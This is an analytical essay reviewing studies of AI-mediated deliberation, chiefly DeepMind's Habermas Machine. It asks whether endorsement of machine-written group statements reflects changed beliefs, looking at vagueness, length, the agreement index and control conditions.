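*Agora* (2026) describes a system for teaching people to find consensus. To avoid rewarding vagueness, its scoring guide assesses a statement's quality separately from its popularity. The guide gives "the wage should be fair" as an example of an ambiguous statement that may win high support but deserve a low score.

A qualified statement can still be specific. For example, "Fine non-voters only if turnout falls below 60% at two elections in a row" is a compromise that makes clear when fines would begin. Readers may also rank a vague statement low because it does not answer the question.

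The pressure towards agreement is also limited because the machine chooses from only 16 drafts. Bakker and colleagues selected their drafting model's training examples by quality rather than agreement, to preserve a range of stances. Some of the pressure could still reach the drafting model indirectly, because after the first round of training, people rated only drafts that the reward model had ranked highly, and those drafts supplied further training examples.

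The machine's designers worry mainly about larger groups. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that using the procedure with many people and optimising for endorsement might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". The essay adds that the statements were informative in groups of up to five, and outside raters found them more informative than statements by human mediators. That may not hold in a group of a thousand, where almost any specific proposal is likely to offend somebody.

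Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, have tested whether vagueness wins support. The team includes Michiel Bakker, one of the machine's designers. They measure how much people disagree about what a text implies. Raters read a text and a series of concrete cases, and judge whether the text permits or prohibits each one. If $\bar{x}_j$ is the average judgement that the text permits case $j$, from 0 to 1, the ambiguity score over $m$ cases is:

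$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} 4\,\bar{x}_j\,(1-\bar{x}_j)$$

A case on which the raters all firmly agree contributes 0, a nine-to-one split contributes 0.36, and an even split contributes 1. Tom and Grace would split evenly on the case of the woman with motor neurone disease, although both had endorsed the statement.

The researchers applied the measure to about 70 Habermas Machine statements on each of eight topics, using only groups whose members had disagreed at the start. The more ambiguous statements received clearly fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more "slightly agree" and neutral ones. The share of people who disagreed changed only modestly, so ambiguity seems to have made supporters less enthusiastic without winning over opponents. The researchers had expected ambiguity to help with agreement by putting off disputes until somebody had to apply the text.

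They found no sign of an advantage on Polis either. In four public consultations, one on ride-hailing in Taiwan and three on climate policy in Austria, ambiguous statements were no better at attracting support from both main opinion groups.

This is the most direct evidence available, and it counts against the simple view that vague texts win because nobody objects to them. If ambiguity makes supporters less enthusiastic and wins over few other people, ambiguous texts should usually do worse in pairwise contests too. But language models invented the cases and simulated the raters. Dong and colleagues compared these simulated raters with real people on only one subject, a set of 20 university policies on speech, and found a moderate rank correlation of 0.48 (1 would mean that both put the policies in the same order). They did not make that comparison for the Habermas Machine statements, and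 did not adjust for the statements' length.

The analysis covers only the statements that participants rated, not the drafts the machine discarded, so it cannot show whether the simulated election tends to pick the vaguer drafts. Researchers could test this by scoring all 16 candidates for vagueness and comparing the winner with the rest.

Bland wording might also come from the drafting rather than the vote. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people and AI agents describe the same abstract shape to one another over 40 rounds, until their descriptions converged. When one participant in eight was an agent, the group settled on concrete comparisons, with words such as "rabbit" and "sit". When three in four were agents, the shared descriptions were more abstract, with words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical", and contained slightly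 fewer ideas for their length.

Nobody in that experiment selected descriptions for endorsement, so the abstraction came from how the agents expressed themselves. Describing a shape is very different from stating a view on assisted dying, and the agents used a different model from the Habermas Machine. Still, the experiment suggests that changing the voting rule might not be enough to make the statements concrete.

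### Several statements instead of one

A system that produces one text for everybody must leave out some disagreements or settle them in somebody's favour. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) instead use a system that returns several statements, each matched to an equal share of the participants. In a pilot on abortion policy, they used the opinions of 100 US residents to produce five statements, so each had to represent 20 people.

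The system asks a language model how well a given statement would represent a given person, and which statement would make the $r$-th most satisfied person in a set as satisfied as possible. If $r$ is the size of the set, the resulting statement is a lowest common denominator, because it is chosen to satisfy the least satisfied person as much as possible. If $r$ is 1, the statement may suit one person perfectly and nobody else. The system builds the slate one statement at a time, so each statement can be specific to its bloc without having to please the remaining participants.

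Fish and colleagues also define when a slate is fair. With $n$ participants and $k$ statements, any group of $n/k$ people is large enough to deserve its own statement. The slate is unfair if one new statement would bring every member of some group of that size up to a certain level of satisfaction, and every member is below that level with the statement they were given.

They considered letting several statements together represent each person, with each statement covering one aspect of the person's view, but rejected this because it would lead to "vague, inoffensive statements" that reveal little about how opinions differ. In their design, each statement has to express a whole viewpoint. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) describes a later system whose instructions to the language model call for "a single, clear stance" with a very high level of detail. That system also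 sets a minimum length for statements.

For Amir, Beth, Carl, Dora and Elin, a slate of two might contain one statement for fines and one against. Readers could then see that the group was divided, but the group would not have the shared text that the Habermas Machine is meant to supply.

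## How strongly have people endorsed machine-written statements?

Most of the evidence comes from studies in which people rate two texts and researchers record which one they rate higher. A participant who clicks "agree" on everything to finish sooner rates both texts alike, so this habit cannot explain why one text does better. But people can prefer one text to another while thinking little of either. Only the ratings themselves can show how many people endorsed a statement, and habits like clicking "agree" on everything can inflate those ratings.

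### The machine against human mediators

Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 people in 75 groups and randomly picked one member of each group as its mediator. The mediators received training in writing group statements and earned a bonus for each statement their group preferred. These bonuses could add up to about half of their base pay. In each of four discussions, the other members read one statement by their mediator and one by the Habermas Machine.

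Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. They also agreed with the machine's statements more strongly, with an odds ratio of 1.36, so the odds of a rating at or above any given point on the scale were 36% higher for the machine's text. If a participant had an even chance of answering "agree" or better to a mediator's statement, the chance for the machine's would be about 58%. The odds ratio for quality was 1.54, which would raise an even chance to about 61%.

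These are modest leads over amateurs. The mediators were ordinary participants with a little training, and they had no critique round, so the experiment compared their only attempt with the machine's first one. The experiment does not show how the machine would do against a professional, or against an amateur who could revise. The researchers emphasized speed more, since the machine wrote its statements in seconds and the mediators needed several minutes.

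The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, even though the researchers had used several pilot tests to find ways of getting longer statements from the mediators. Length affected the rankings and both kinds of rating. Participants still agreed more with the machine's statements when the researchers controlled for length, but the main article reports this check only for the agreement ratings, so the 56% may be partly due to length.

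Bakker and colleagues tested a forerunner of the machine by showing people three of its statements alongside the opinions written by the other three members of their group. In 78% of cases, participants agreed more on average with the machine's statements than with their peers' opinions. When the researchers compared each person's favourite statement with their favourite opinion, the statement was preferred 65% of the time, or 59.5% on topics that were new to the model. But the peers had written their own views without being asked to find wording that others could share. The machine's lead was smaller in 2024, when the human writers were given that task and a bonus for doing it well.

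Tessler and colleagues also asked 155 people who had taken no part in the discussions to judge the statements on nine qualities. These raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the mediators', less illogical, better at capturing the majority's view, and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. Their ratings showed no reliable difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority's view, or were polarising.

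Only the result for clarity and informativeness is strong. The other three differences would not remain statistically significant after a standard correction for testing nine qualities at once. The article's one-page summary lists "perceived fairness" among the qualities on which outside judges rated the machine higher. This may be based on the finding about the writer's own opinion, because the judges saw no difference in how fairly the statements summarised the group.

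The best-supported difference between the two sets of statements is therefore how well they were written. People like Omar, who already held the view, could agree more strongly with a clearer text without the group's beliefs moving any closer together.

### Did people like the revisions because they had worked on them?

Tessler and colleagues studied the critique round with another 1,692 people in 349 groups, recruited in three batches. At the end of each discussion, participants chose between the winning first draft and the winning revision. They chose the revision 68% of the time in the first batch, 64% in the second and 66% in the third. The preference remained after the researchers controlled for length.

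Every participant had written a critique before seeing the revision. They might have favoured the revision because they had worked for it, a bias that psychologists call effort justification, or because it came later.

To check this, the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people in 50 groups. Everyone wrote a critique as usual. The machine then wrote some new statements using the critiques and others without them, and participants rated and ranked both kinds. Participants had made the same effort before reading either kind, so effort could not explain a preference for one. The groups still ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, and this again held after controlling for length.

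This is good evidence that the critiques made participants like the statements more, but it doesn't show why. Suppose Carl complains that the first draft ignores the cost of collecting fines, and the new draft mentions it. He may prefer the new draft because it is closer to what he believes, or because it shows that somebody took notice of him, which would be a kind of ratification.

A 2022 analysis by Bakker and colleagues better separates agreement with a statement from judgments of its quality. They sometimes left one or two of a group's five opinions out of the material they gave the model, without telling anyone. The people whose opinions were left out agreed with the resulting statements less than the other members did, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale, but rated the quality of the statements about the same.

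Nobody knew whose opinions the model had seen, so everyone had the same grounds for thinking the process fair. Neither ratification nor a habit of agreeing can therefore explain why people rated statements higher when the model had seen their opinions. At least part of their agreement must have depended on what the statements said. The difference is fairly small, less than half the distance between "somewhat agree" and "agree". A statement written without a person's opinion could still get most of the rating they would have given it otherwise, perhaps because other members had said similar things.

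### How many people agreed?

The main text of the 2024 article describes endorsement as high and charts the ratings, but it does not give the share of participants who agreed. Endorsement was "similarly high" in a virtual citizens' assembly that Tessler and colleagues held in spring 2023. They recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. The participants met online for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions on topics including immigration, Brexit and the minimum wage. They too preferred the revised statements to the first drafts. The high ratings therefore don't seem to depend on the habits of people who regularly take part in online studies.

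The 2022 study gives firmer figures. Bakker and colleagues looked at the roughly half of discussions in which group members had started on different sides of the position statement. They tested four versions of their system, each of which supplied two statements per discussion. Their appendix reports how often a statement divided the group less than the original position had, and how often every member at least somewhat agreed with a statement.

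| How the system produced its statements | Statements that divided the group less than the position did | Divided groups in which everyone at least somewhat agreed with a statement |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with written instructions only | 54.6% | 33.8% |
| The same model with three examples to follow | 53.1% | 31.6% |
| Model with further training, first draft used | 58.8% | 31.9% |
| Model with further training, best of 16 drafts by predicted agreement | 65.6% | 40.8% |

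In about four out of ten divided groups, the full system found a statement that everyone could support. That is impressive for a few minutes' work among strangers who had just taken opposite sides. In the other groups, neither of its two statements satisfied everyone.

The figure for unanimity also counts "somewhat agree", which people with reservations may choose. Statements from a language model given only written instructions won unanimous agreement in about a third of divided groups. Training the model and selecting among its drafts raised that share by seven percentage points, but the margins of error for the two versions overlap. Much of the unanimity seems to come from giving people any competent summary of their own opinions.

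Bakker and colleagues write that they "do not know exactly why the statements are preferred". They note that the full system also received more of the highest quality ratings, so people may have preferred its statements because they were more sensible or better written. The agreement scale did not record people's reasons, so the ratings cannot show whether this was why.

### "How well does this summary capture your viewpoint?"

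Other projects have asked participants different questions, some of which would distinguish between people who all answer "agree". The abortion policy pilot in *Generative Social Choice* produced five statements from the opinions of 100 Americans. Participants answered the question "how well does this summary capture your viewpoint on abortion?" Ruth might agree to a statement as a basis for discussing safeguards, but her honest answer to this question would have to be "poorly", while Omar's could be "exceptionally".

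Those were two of the seven possible answers, which ran from "very poorly" through "moderately" and "well" to "exceptionally". The researchers deliberately put more options at the top of the scale so that people could distinguish a statement they broadly agreed with from one that matched their view in detail.

They then recruited a second sample of 100 people, who had not contributed to the statements, and asked them to rate all five, along with five more that a language model had written in a single attempt after reading the original opinions. The researchers used the ratings to assign 20 people to each of the system's statements in the way that made the average rating as high as possible. Of the 100 people, 54 said that their assigned statement captured their viewpoint "exceptionally" and 30 said "excellently". Only one rated it below "well".

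The matching explains much of this success. A person opposed to abortion received the statement against it and did not have to endorse the three that clearly supported a right to choose. The assigned statements had an average rating of 5.31 on a scale from 0 to 6, while the average across all ten statements and all raters was 2.74, between "moderately" and "well". So the result means that most people could find their view among the five statements, not that 84% of Americans would endorse any one of them. The statements from the single attempt did nearly as well, with 78 people giving one of the top two answers.

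The second sample is more useful than the first for interpreting endorsement. Its members had not taken part in producing the statements, so they had little reason to approve of them out of loyalty, and they had no discussion that could have persuaded them. They also gave many low ratings, which people who agree out of habit would not do. High ratings in this sample are therefore good evidence that a statement expressed what someone already thought, though they do not show that it did so better than the person's own words.

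The question would not distinguish Tom from Grace, since both think the statement on assisted dying captures their view. The first survey might have, because after each rating it asked people to explain it in their own words and to mention parts of the statement they agreed with, disagreed with or wanted to make more concrete. If Tom had mentioned six months to live, his explanation would have shown that his view differed from Grace's.

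### Asking whether someone became wiser

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) deals with the problem of ambiguous words at an earlier stage. The study asked 500 Americans what a chatbot should consider when answering a difficult question, such as a request for advice from a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. A second chatbot then interviewed each participant about what they pay attention to when making such choices and turned the answers into a "values card", which the participant could edit until satisfied.

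The cards are meant to show whether people who use the same word mean the same thing by it. One person who values honesty may care about qualifying claims to fit the evidence, while another cares about speaking in a way that feels true to themselves. The paper criticises an earlier project, Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public voted on short principles for a chatbot to follow. Two people can both vote for a principle about honesty, and no one could tell from the votes that they mean different things by it.

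Participants then read three short stories, each about a fictional person who moved from one participant's value to another's. They judged whether that person had become wiser, answering yes, no or not sure. When a majority said yes, the researchers recorded the second value as wiser than the first in that context. The resulting "moral graph" connected 85 values by 100 such judgements.

This question calls for a moral judgement more directly than "do you agree?" does. Daniel's belief that the process was fair would give him no reason to answer yes. But a language model wrote the stories, with instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The paper acknowledges that the model's biases could affect the results. A reader may also accept that a character has grown wiser without adopting the character's new value.

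A follow-up survey asked, "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" This is close to asking about better articulation, but it combines the values people submitted with those they voted for, so someone could say yes because their own card was accurate, whatever they thought of the values they had voted for. In the same survey, 70.3% of participants said they had learned something about other people's values and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants, but people can do both and still disagree about abortion.

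### Finding a text helpful

Community Notes lets users of the social network X attach corrections to misleading posts. Users rate one another's notes, and X displays a note only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. In *Supernotes*, De, Baxter and colleagues (2024) had a language model combine the existing notes on a post into 100 new candidates. They then simulated a jury of users to choose the candidate most likely to qualify for display.

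Forty-two Americans, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning, compared the winning machine-written candidate with the best existing note on a post, without being told which was which. They rated each as "not helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "helpful", then chose the more helpful of the two, picking the machine-written note 75.2% of the time. In a follow-up with 20 people, the winning candidate beat a random one from the same model 61.5% of the time, so choosing among the drafts helped too.

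The researchers tested only posts for which their own scoring model already preferred the machine's note to the best existing one. This probably flatters the machine. Their results also illustrate how little a preference can say about absolute support. X's scoring system requires a score of 0.4 before it counts a note as helpful. The machine's notes averaged 0.32 and the existing ones 0.24, so a typical machine-written note won three choices out of four and still fell short of the threshold. (Each note had only about five raters, which makes the scores rough.)

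A reader may rate a note "helpful" as background while rejecting the conclusion its writer wanted people to draw. Of the six states, acceptance is the closest to this rating, because the reader is willing to rely on the note when judging a post. Most notes concern facts, and a "helpful" rating doesn't show whether two readers share a moral view. Participants also rated each note's sources, clarity, coverage, context and tone. The machine's notes scored highest on all five, most clearly on context and sources, which suggests that people preferred them largely because they contained more information.

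### When an AI agent does the endorsing

*Habermolt* reports on a public platform with 140 deliberations and 159 AI agents. The agents write opinions and rank the group statements on behalf of their users, who need not be present. This takes the paper a step further from the original question, since a statement can win without any person reading it.

The agents' rankings are only as informative as their knowledge of the people they represent. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike (average similarity 0.745, where 1 is the maximum) than opinions they wrote after interviewing their users on the topic (0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. The researchers suspect that the language models' tendencies were replacing what the agents knew about their users. Agreement among such agents could therefore come from the models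 they run on, even if their users disagree.

Users can correct their agent's opinions and rankings at any time, and a weekly email shows each user one recent action that may have misrepresented them. A user who reads a ranking and doesn't correct it may approve of it, or may not care enough to change it. A user who never opens the email still has a ranking on record, but may have no view of the statement.

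## Did the participants change their minds?

Comparing participants' position ratings from before and after the discussions can show whether their views moved, which endorsements cannot. Tessler and colleagues made this comparison and found that groups ended slightly less divided than they began. The ratings alone do not show whether participants' beliefs changed.

### One change of sides in every five discussions

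The researchers measured division with a group agreement index. They took the share of a group that agreed with the claim to any degree and the share that disagreed, and calculated the gap in percentage points. For a group of $n$ people:

$$G = 100 \times \frac{|\,n_{\text{agree}} - n_{\text{disagree}}\,|}{n}$$

Neutral members count towards $n$ but not towards either side. The index is 100 when everyone takes the same side and close to zero when the group splits evenly.

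The index rose on average by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three batches of participants who used the machine and wrote critiques. The number of people who must change position to produce such a rise depends on how they move, as the examples below show for a group of five.

| What one member does | Group before | Group after | Change in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only opponent becomes a supporter | 4 for, 1 against | 5 for | +40 |
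| The only neutral member becomes a supporter | 4 for, 1 neutral | 5 for | +20 |
| A supporter joins the only opponent | 4 for, 1 against | 3 for, 2 against | −40 |
| A supporter becomes an opponent in an almost even group | 3 for, 2 against | 2 for, 3 against | 0 |
| An opponent goes from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree" | 4 for, 1 against | 4 for, 1 against | 0 |

A rise of eight points is therefore about what we would see if one person in every five discussions switched from the smaller side to the larger and nobody else moved. Five discussions involve 25 position ratings, so this is a net change of sides in one rating out of 25. The figures for the three batches are about one in 23, one in 22 and one in 34. If the people who moved had started out neutral, it would have taken twice as many of them to produce the same rise.

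Unanimity rose more sharply. In the first batch, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side went from 22.8% to 38.6%, and the other two batches showed similar shifts. Unanimity can increase by two-thirds even when very few people change sides, because many groups of five start out only one person short of it. If each additional unanimous group needed just one person to move, those moves would account for between three and six of the 8.6 points, depending on whether the person had been neutral or opposed.

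The index is a crude measure of opinion. A move from "somewhat disagree" to "somewhat agree" and a move from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree" are both two steps on the seven-point scale, but only the first can affect the index. Movements in opposite directions can also cancel out, so more people may have changed their ratings than the average suggests, some of them away from the rest of their group.

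### What participants reported about themselves

In the surveys after each discussion, participants preferred the group's text to their own in 66.6% of rounds but reported moving "closer to the group opinion" in only 30.1%. They reported no change of view in 60.3% and some other change in 4.6%.

The published figures don't show how often participants gave each combination of the two answers. But if both questions cover the same rounds, participants must have chosen the group's text without reporting a move towards the group in at least 36.5% of those rounds.

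Some of those people may have changed their views in another way, or may not have answered the question about change. Even if everyone who didn't report "no change" had chosen the group's text, they would account for 39.7% of rounds. So in at least 26.9% of rounds, participants reported no change in their view and still thought the group's text expressed it better than their own. The true share could be as high as 60.3%.

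Better articulation is the obvious explanation, and Omar would give these answers. The question also made them likely because it included only two texts, one of which the participant had written in five minutes.

The other states also fit the evidence. Ruth might choose the group's text because she wants the group to work from it, Daniel because he thinks the process was fair, and Priya because it was the last thing on the screen. Tom and Grace could both report no change and choose the text while still disagreeing about who counts as dying. Even a new shared belief is possible when some members report no change, because Helen could come to hold a belief that those members already held.

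The reported movement is harder to reconcile with the position ratings. People reported moving closer to the group in nearly a third of rounds, but the index rose only as much as it would from one net change of sides in 25 ratings. The two findings are compatible if most of the movement was slight. A supporter of fines for non-voters might become less sure after reading the group's statement but still support them. Another might come to like the plan for raising turnout without fines, which the fixed claim doesn't mention. Some people may also have reported movement because it seemed the open-minded answer, and others may have moved without noticing.

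### Reading other people's opinions was not enough

The group statements contained other people's views, so participants might have shifted their positions simply because they learned what the others thought. To test this, Tessler and colleagues recruited another 372 people in 75 groups for an opinion exposure control. These participants read and rated one another's opinions but saw no group statement.

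Their index fell by an estimated half a point, with a margin of error of about two points either way. This change was well below the rises in the main batches, and the difference between the two conditions was statistically significant.

This control helps rule out some simple explanations, including that people's answers become more alike when researchers ask the same question twice. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) found this effect in two international deliberations organised with Meta, which involved 6,342 and 1,529 people. A randomly assigned comparison group only answered the opinion survey twice, without receiving the briefing material, yet its members' opinions consistently became less spread out. The DeepMind control group also answered twice, but its index stayed flat, so repetition probably doesn't explain the rise in the other groups.

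However, the control does not isolate the effect of the group statement, because its participants also skipped the critique. People in the main batches had to read a text closely enough to write about its faults, and doing so might have changed some of their minds no matter who wrote it.

The experiment with human mediators is relevant because it had no critique stage either. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found that opinions converged to a similar extent in discussions where the group preferred the human mediator's statement to the machine's.

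| Condition | What participants read | Wrote a critique? | Group agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three main batches | Statements by the machine | Yes | Rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points |
| Opinion exposure control | One another's opinions | No | No reliable change |
| Discussions won by a human mediator | One statement by the mediator and one by the machine | No | Rose to a similar extent |

So convergence doesn't seem to require critiques or a winning text written by a machine. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the mediation procedure itself, in which somebody collects private views and proposes a common text, may cause it. That is plausible, but the comparison is weaker than a planned experiment. The researchers selected these discussions by their result. A group that liked its mediator's statement may have been readier to agree in the first place, and its members had also read the machine's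 text.

The article's one-page summary claims more than the control group supports. It reports that views did not converge "when discussants directly exchanged views, unmediated", but participants in the control group exchanged views only by reading and rating one another's paragraphs. They could not ask questions or answer objections.

Live discussion can change opinions even without a group statement. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, put 1,173 Americans into groups of three to discuss a policy by text chat. The policies included work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and police use of live facial recognition. Before the chat, participants spent seven minutes watching an unrelated video, answering written questions about their own view, or talking to a chatbot instructed to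 stay neutral and help them examine their reasoning.

Li and colleagues asked for each person's stance at the start, after the seven minutes, and after the group chat to see when it changed. Among people who had watched the video or reflected on their own, opinions changed after the group chat. Among those who had talked to the chatbot, opinions changed after that conversation, before any contact with their group.

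Taken with the DeepMind control, this suggests that reading a set of opinions changes minds less than replying to a person or a machine does. In the American experiment, written reflection alone did not change people's views, which is mild evidence that writing critiques was not what changed them in the British one. But criticising someone else's text differs from examining one's own view, and only an experiment that varied the critique alone could show whether it mattered.

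### Drifting towards the majority

About 77% of the discussions in the main batches began with some disagreement. The side that started with more supporters gained ground in 29% to 32% of discussions, depending on the batch, and the smaller side gained ground in 20% to 26%. In at least 42% of discussions, neither side grew.

The smaller side's gains show that people were not all following the majority, but some of those gains may be random. If position ratings are anywhere near as unsteady as the repeated statement ratings in the 2022 study, some members of each group will switch between agreeing and disagreeing by chance, which can enlarge either side. The stronger evidence is that, across all the main batches, ratings moved reliably towards whichever position the majority had held at the start.

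Such a drift has at least two explanations. The majority may have had better arguments, or at least supplied more of the arguments in the group's statement. Or people may have noticed which way the group leaned and moved that way.

Tessler and colleagues tried to test a version of the second explanation, that people drifted simply because they had to judge several statements on the majority's side. They used a computer model to place every text on a scale from "yes" to "no" on the question, then counted how many of each group's statements fell on the majority's side of the group's middle opinion. Groups that saw more of these statements did not move reliably further towards the majority. The researchers conclude that any movement came from what the statements said rather than from mere exposure to the majority view.

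That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. Which side a statement favours is part of its content. If the arguments in the statements persuaded people, groups that read more statements for the majority's side should also have moved further towards it, unless the quality of the arguments mattered much more than their number. The lack of a clear relationship is therefore about as much evidence against persuasion as against exposure. The estimate was also slightly positive, so a weak relationship remains possible.

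Another analysis links endorsement to changes in position more directly. The researchers predicted each person's final position rating from that person's first rating and the other group members' first ratings. The others' ratings had more influence on people who endorsed the final group statement more strongly. Tessler and colleagues take this to suggest that a good statement of common ground "allowed people to shift their perspective".

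This is what one would expect if Helen read the statement, found it convincing, and moved towards the others. But the other members' views might have already won her over, perhaps while she was reading an early draft, and she then rated the final statement highly because it matched what she now thought. Or accommodating people may both rate the text highly and adjust their position to suit the group. Participants were not randomly assigned to endorse a statement strongly or weakly, so the correlation is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

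It does at least show that endorsement was somewhat related to position. If everyone who endorsed a statement had merely chosen not to object to it, their endorsements should have been unrelated to how far they moved towards the others.

### Question by question in the citizens' assembly

Groups in the main batches discussed different questions, so their results don't show whether opinion moved in a particular direction. In the 200-person virtual citizens' assembly, all the groups discussed the same nine questions, and the index rose within groups as it had in the main batches. Tessler and colleagues then looked for shifts in opinion across the whole assembly and found some evidence of them on five of the questions.

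| Position | Before | After | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% agreed | 75% agreed | Strong |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% agreed | 51% agreed | Strong |
| Encourage national pride | 42% agreed | 57% agreed | Marginal |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% agreed | 85% agreed | Marginal |
| Reach net zero carbon emissions | 75% agreed | 80% agreed | Marginal |
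| Provide universal free childcare from birth | 33% disagreed | 41% disagreed | Not statistically significant |

Ratings on Brexit did not change at all, and the questions about the retirement age and the value of the internet were also not among the five. The analysis was exploratory, and with nine questions, one or two marginal results could easily be due to chance. The shifts on prisons and asylum are harder to dismiss, since each had less than a one in a thousand probability of arising by chance.

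These are considerable shifts for fifteen minutes' discussion of each question, without the expert evidence that a citizens' assembly normally hears. The GovLab reports that Tessler, asked in 2025 about polarised topics such as Brexit, described the shifts in opinion as small but significant and said that deeply entrenched issues were largely unaffected. This is what one would expect if people were answering sincerely, since participants who changed their ratings merely to please the researchers would have had the same reason to do so on Brexit. But people may find it easier to oblige the researchers on prisons, an issue on which they have never had to take sides in public.

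A shift like this is different from agreement. On asylum, support rose from 39% to 51%, but the assembly was no closer to sharing a view, because it was now divided almost equally between supporters and everyone else. On prisons, by contrast, the shift enlarged an existing majority.

If many separate groups move in the same direction, one possible cause is the language model that wrote all their statements. A model can acquire political leanings from its training text and might tilt every group's statement the same way. But the shifts don't fit a simple political slant, since the assembly became friendlier both to asylum seekers and to national pride and, if anything, less supportive of free childcare.

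Tessler and colleagues also tested for slant statistically. For each group and question, they calculated how often the machine's statements were more favourable to the position than the group's middle opinion. They estimated that groups with more favourable statements moved further towards the position, but as with the test for exposure, the estimate was too uncertain to count as an effect. The test also relies on differences between groups, so it would not have detected a tilt if the machine had slanted all the statements on asylum by the same amount. A text can also influence readers through what it mentions or leaves out, even if it stays in the middle on the question.

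Even if its statements weren't slanted, the machine could also affect opinions through its reputation, because participants knew that an algorithm had written them. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg's response to the study. They are concerned that people may have trusted the machine because they thought it was objective, and that this trust may have come from misunderstanding how it worked. Sætra similarly argues in CACM that people who see a machine as neutral may examine its statements less critically.

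Some participants may have changed their positions mostly out of deference to the source rather than because of the reasons in the text. Participants also converged in discussions won by human mediators, which suggests that deference to a machine is not essential. But those mediators were other participants assigned to the role, and people may defer to that role too. To test for deference, researchers would have to show people the same text attributed to different sources.

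### From a changed rating to a changed belief

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* infers from the fall in division "that some amount of belief change occurred". This is probably true of at least some participants. They gave their ratings in private, so they had no need to save face in front of the group. According to the same essay, participants surveyed after the discussions almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view. When people only read one another's opinions, their ratings did not change, although they too could have conformed to what they read.

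None of this fully rules out conformity, because people can go along with others without feeling pressured. Readers may also find little to conform to in four separate paragraphs, whereas a text labelled as the group's opinion makes clear what the group is supposed to think.

The larger problem is that the position ratings did not test whether participants' views carried over to other settings and wordings, as beliefs should. Participants rated the same sentence on the same website, within about an hour. The researchers collected the second rating after all three discussions, so for the first question about half an hour and two other topics had intervened, which is a very short test of whether a view lasts. The main text of the article gives the results for all three questions together and reports no later follow-up. A follow-up would have been easy at the assembly, because its members came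 back in the second and third weeks.

Over so short a period, people who accepted the group's conclusion without believing it could give the same ratings as people who believed it, if they kept treating it as settled until the session ended.

A person can also change a rating because they come to understand the claim differently. Suppose someone first reads "we should be trying to reduce the number of people in prison" as a call to release prisoners early, and disagrees. The group's statement covers preventing crime and treating addiction, and at the end of the session she reads the same claim as a call for prevention, and agrees. She may have thought all along that prevention was a good idea and early release a bad one. If so, the index has risen even though her views about prisons haven't changed.

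Even a lasting change of belief might be only about the facts, which the machine does not check. Someone could come to support a higher minimum wage after reading that it would eliminate fewer jobs than they had feared, without changing their view of what employers owe workers.

### What the individual ratings could add

The average rise in the index also does not show how opinions moved within groups. Goyal and colleagues point out that opinions can become less spread out in two very different ways. Everyone may move part of the way towards the middle, as simple conformity would produce. Or some people may reconsider and change places with others, which is more likely if they are responding to particular arguments.

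Suppose Amir, Beth, Elin, Dora and Carl rate the claim "the government should fine people who do not vote" on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). The table gives their ratings before the discussion and two possible results.

| Member | Before | After, if all keep their order | After, if some change places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Beth | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Elin | 3 | 3 | 3 |
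| Dora | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Carl | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both results contain the same set of five ratings, and both raise the group agreement index from 20 to 40. In one, the two supporters of fines have become less supportive, and no one has moved past anyone else in support for fines. In the other, Amir has gone from the strongest supporter to an opponent, and Dora has gone from opposing fines to neutral.

To tell such cases apart, Goyal and colleagues use Kendall's rank correlation. It takes every pair of people and checks whether the one with the higher rating before still has the higher rating afterwards. When there are no ties:

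$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Five people form ten pairs. If every pair keeps its order, $\tau$ is 1. In the last column of the table, six pairs keep their order and four reverse it, so $\tau$ is $(6 - 4)/10 = 0.2$. $\tau$ would also be 1 if everyone shifted by the same amount in the same direction.

In the two deliberations with Meta, the order of participants' opinions relative to one another changed more than it did among people who only answered the surveys, on 97% of the questions in one event and 93% in the other. The spread of participants' opinions grew on some questions and shrank on others. Judged by convergence alone, the survey-only group would have looked more consistently successful than the participants. Careless answers also change the order, so a low $\tau$ means little without a comparison group like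 the one Goyal and colleagues used.

They also looked for signs that participants were responding to reasons. In a third event, with 617 American participants, they had a language model code 6,232 remarks for the position expressed, how well the speaker justified it, and whether the remark added anything new. Groups tended to move towards positions their members had supported aloud, more so when speakers justified them better. Novelty made no comparable difference. Even participants who had not spoken on a topic moved with their group, though slightly less. The event had no comparison group, and groups that give good reasons may differ in other ways, but these results are closer to evidence of persuasion than a fall in disagreement is.

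Tessler and colleagues have published their study's data, including the individual position ratings, so other researchers could apply both methods to the machine's groups and to the opinion exposure control. Dong and colleagues used the first position ratings in their work on ambiguity, but only to pick out divided groups. A fuller reanalysis could count how many participants switched sides and how many only softened their positions. It could also check whether those who switched had read a statement that answered the reasons in their original paragraph.

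## Why might someone endorse a statement without believing it?

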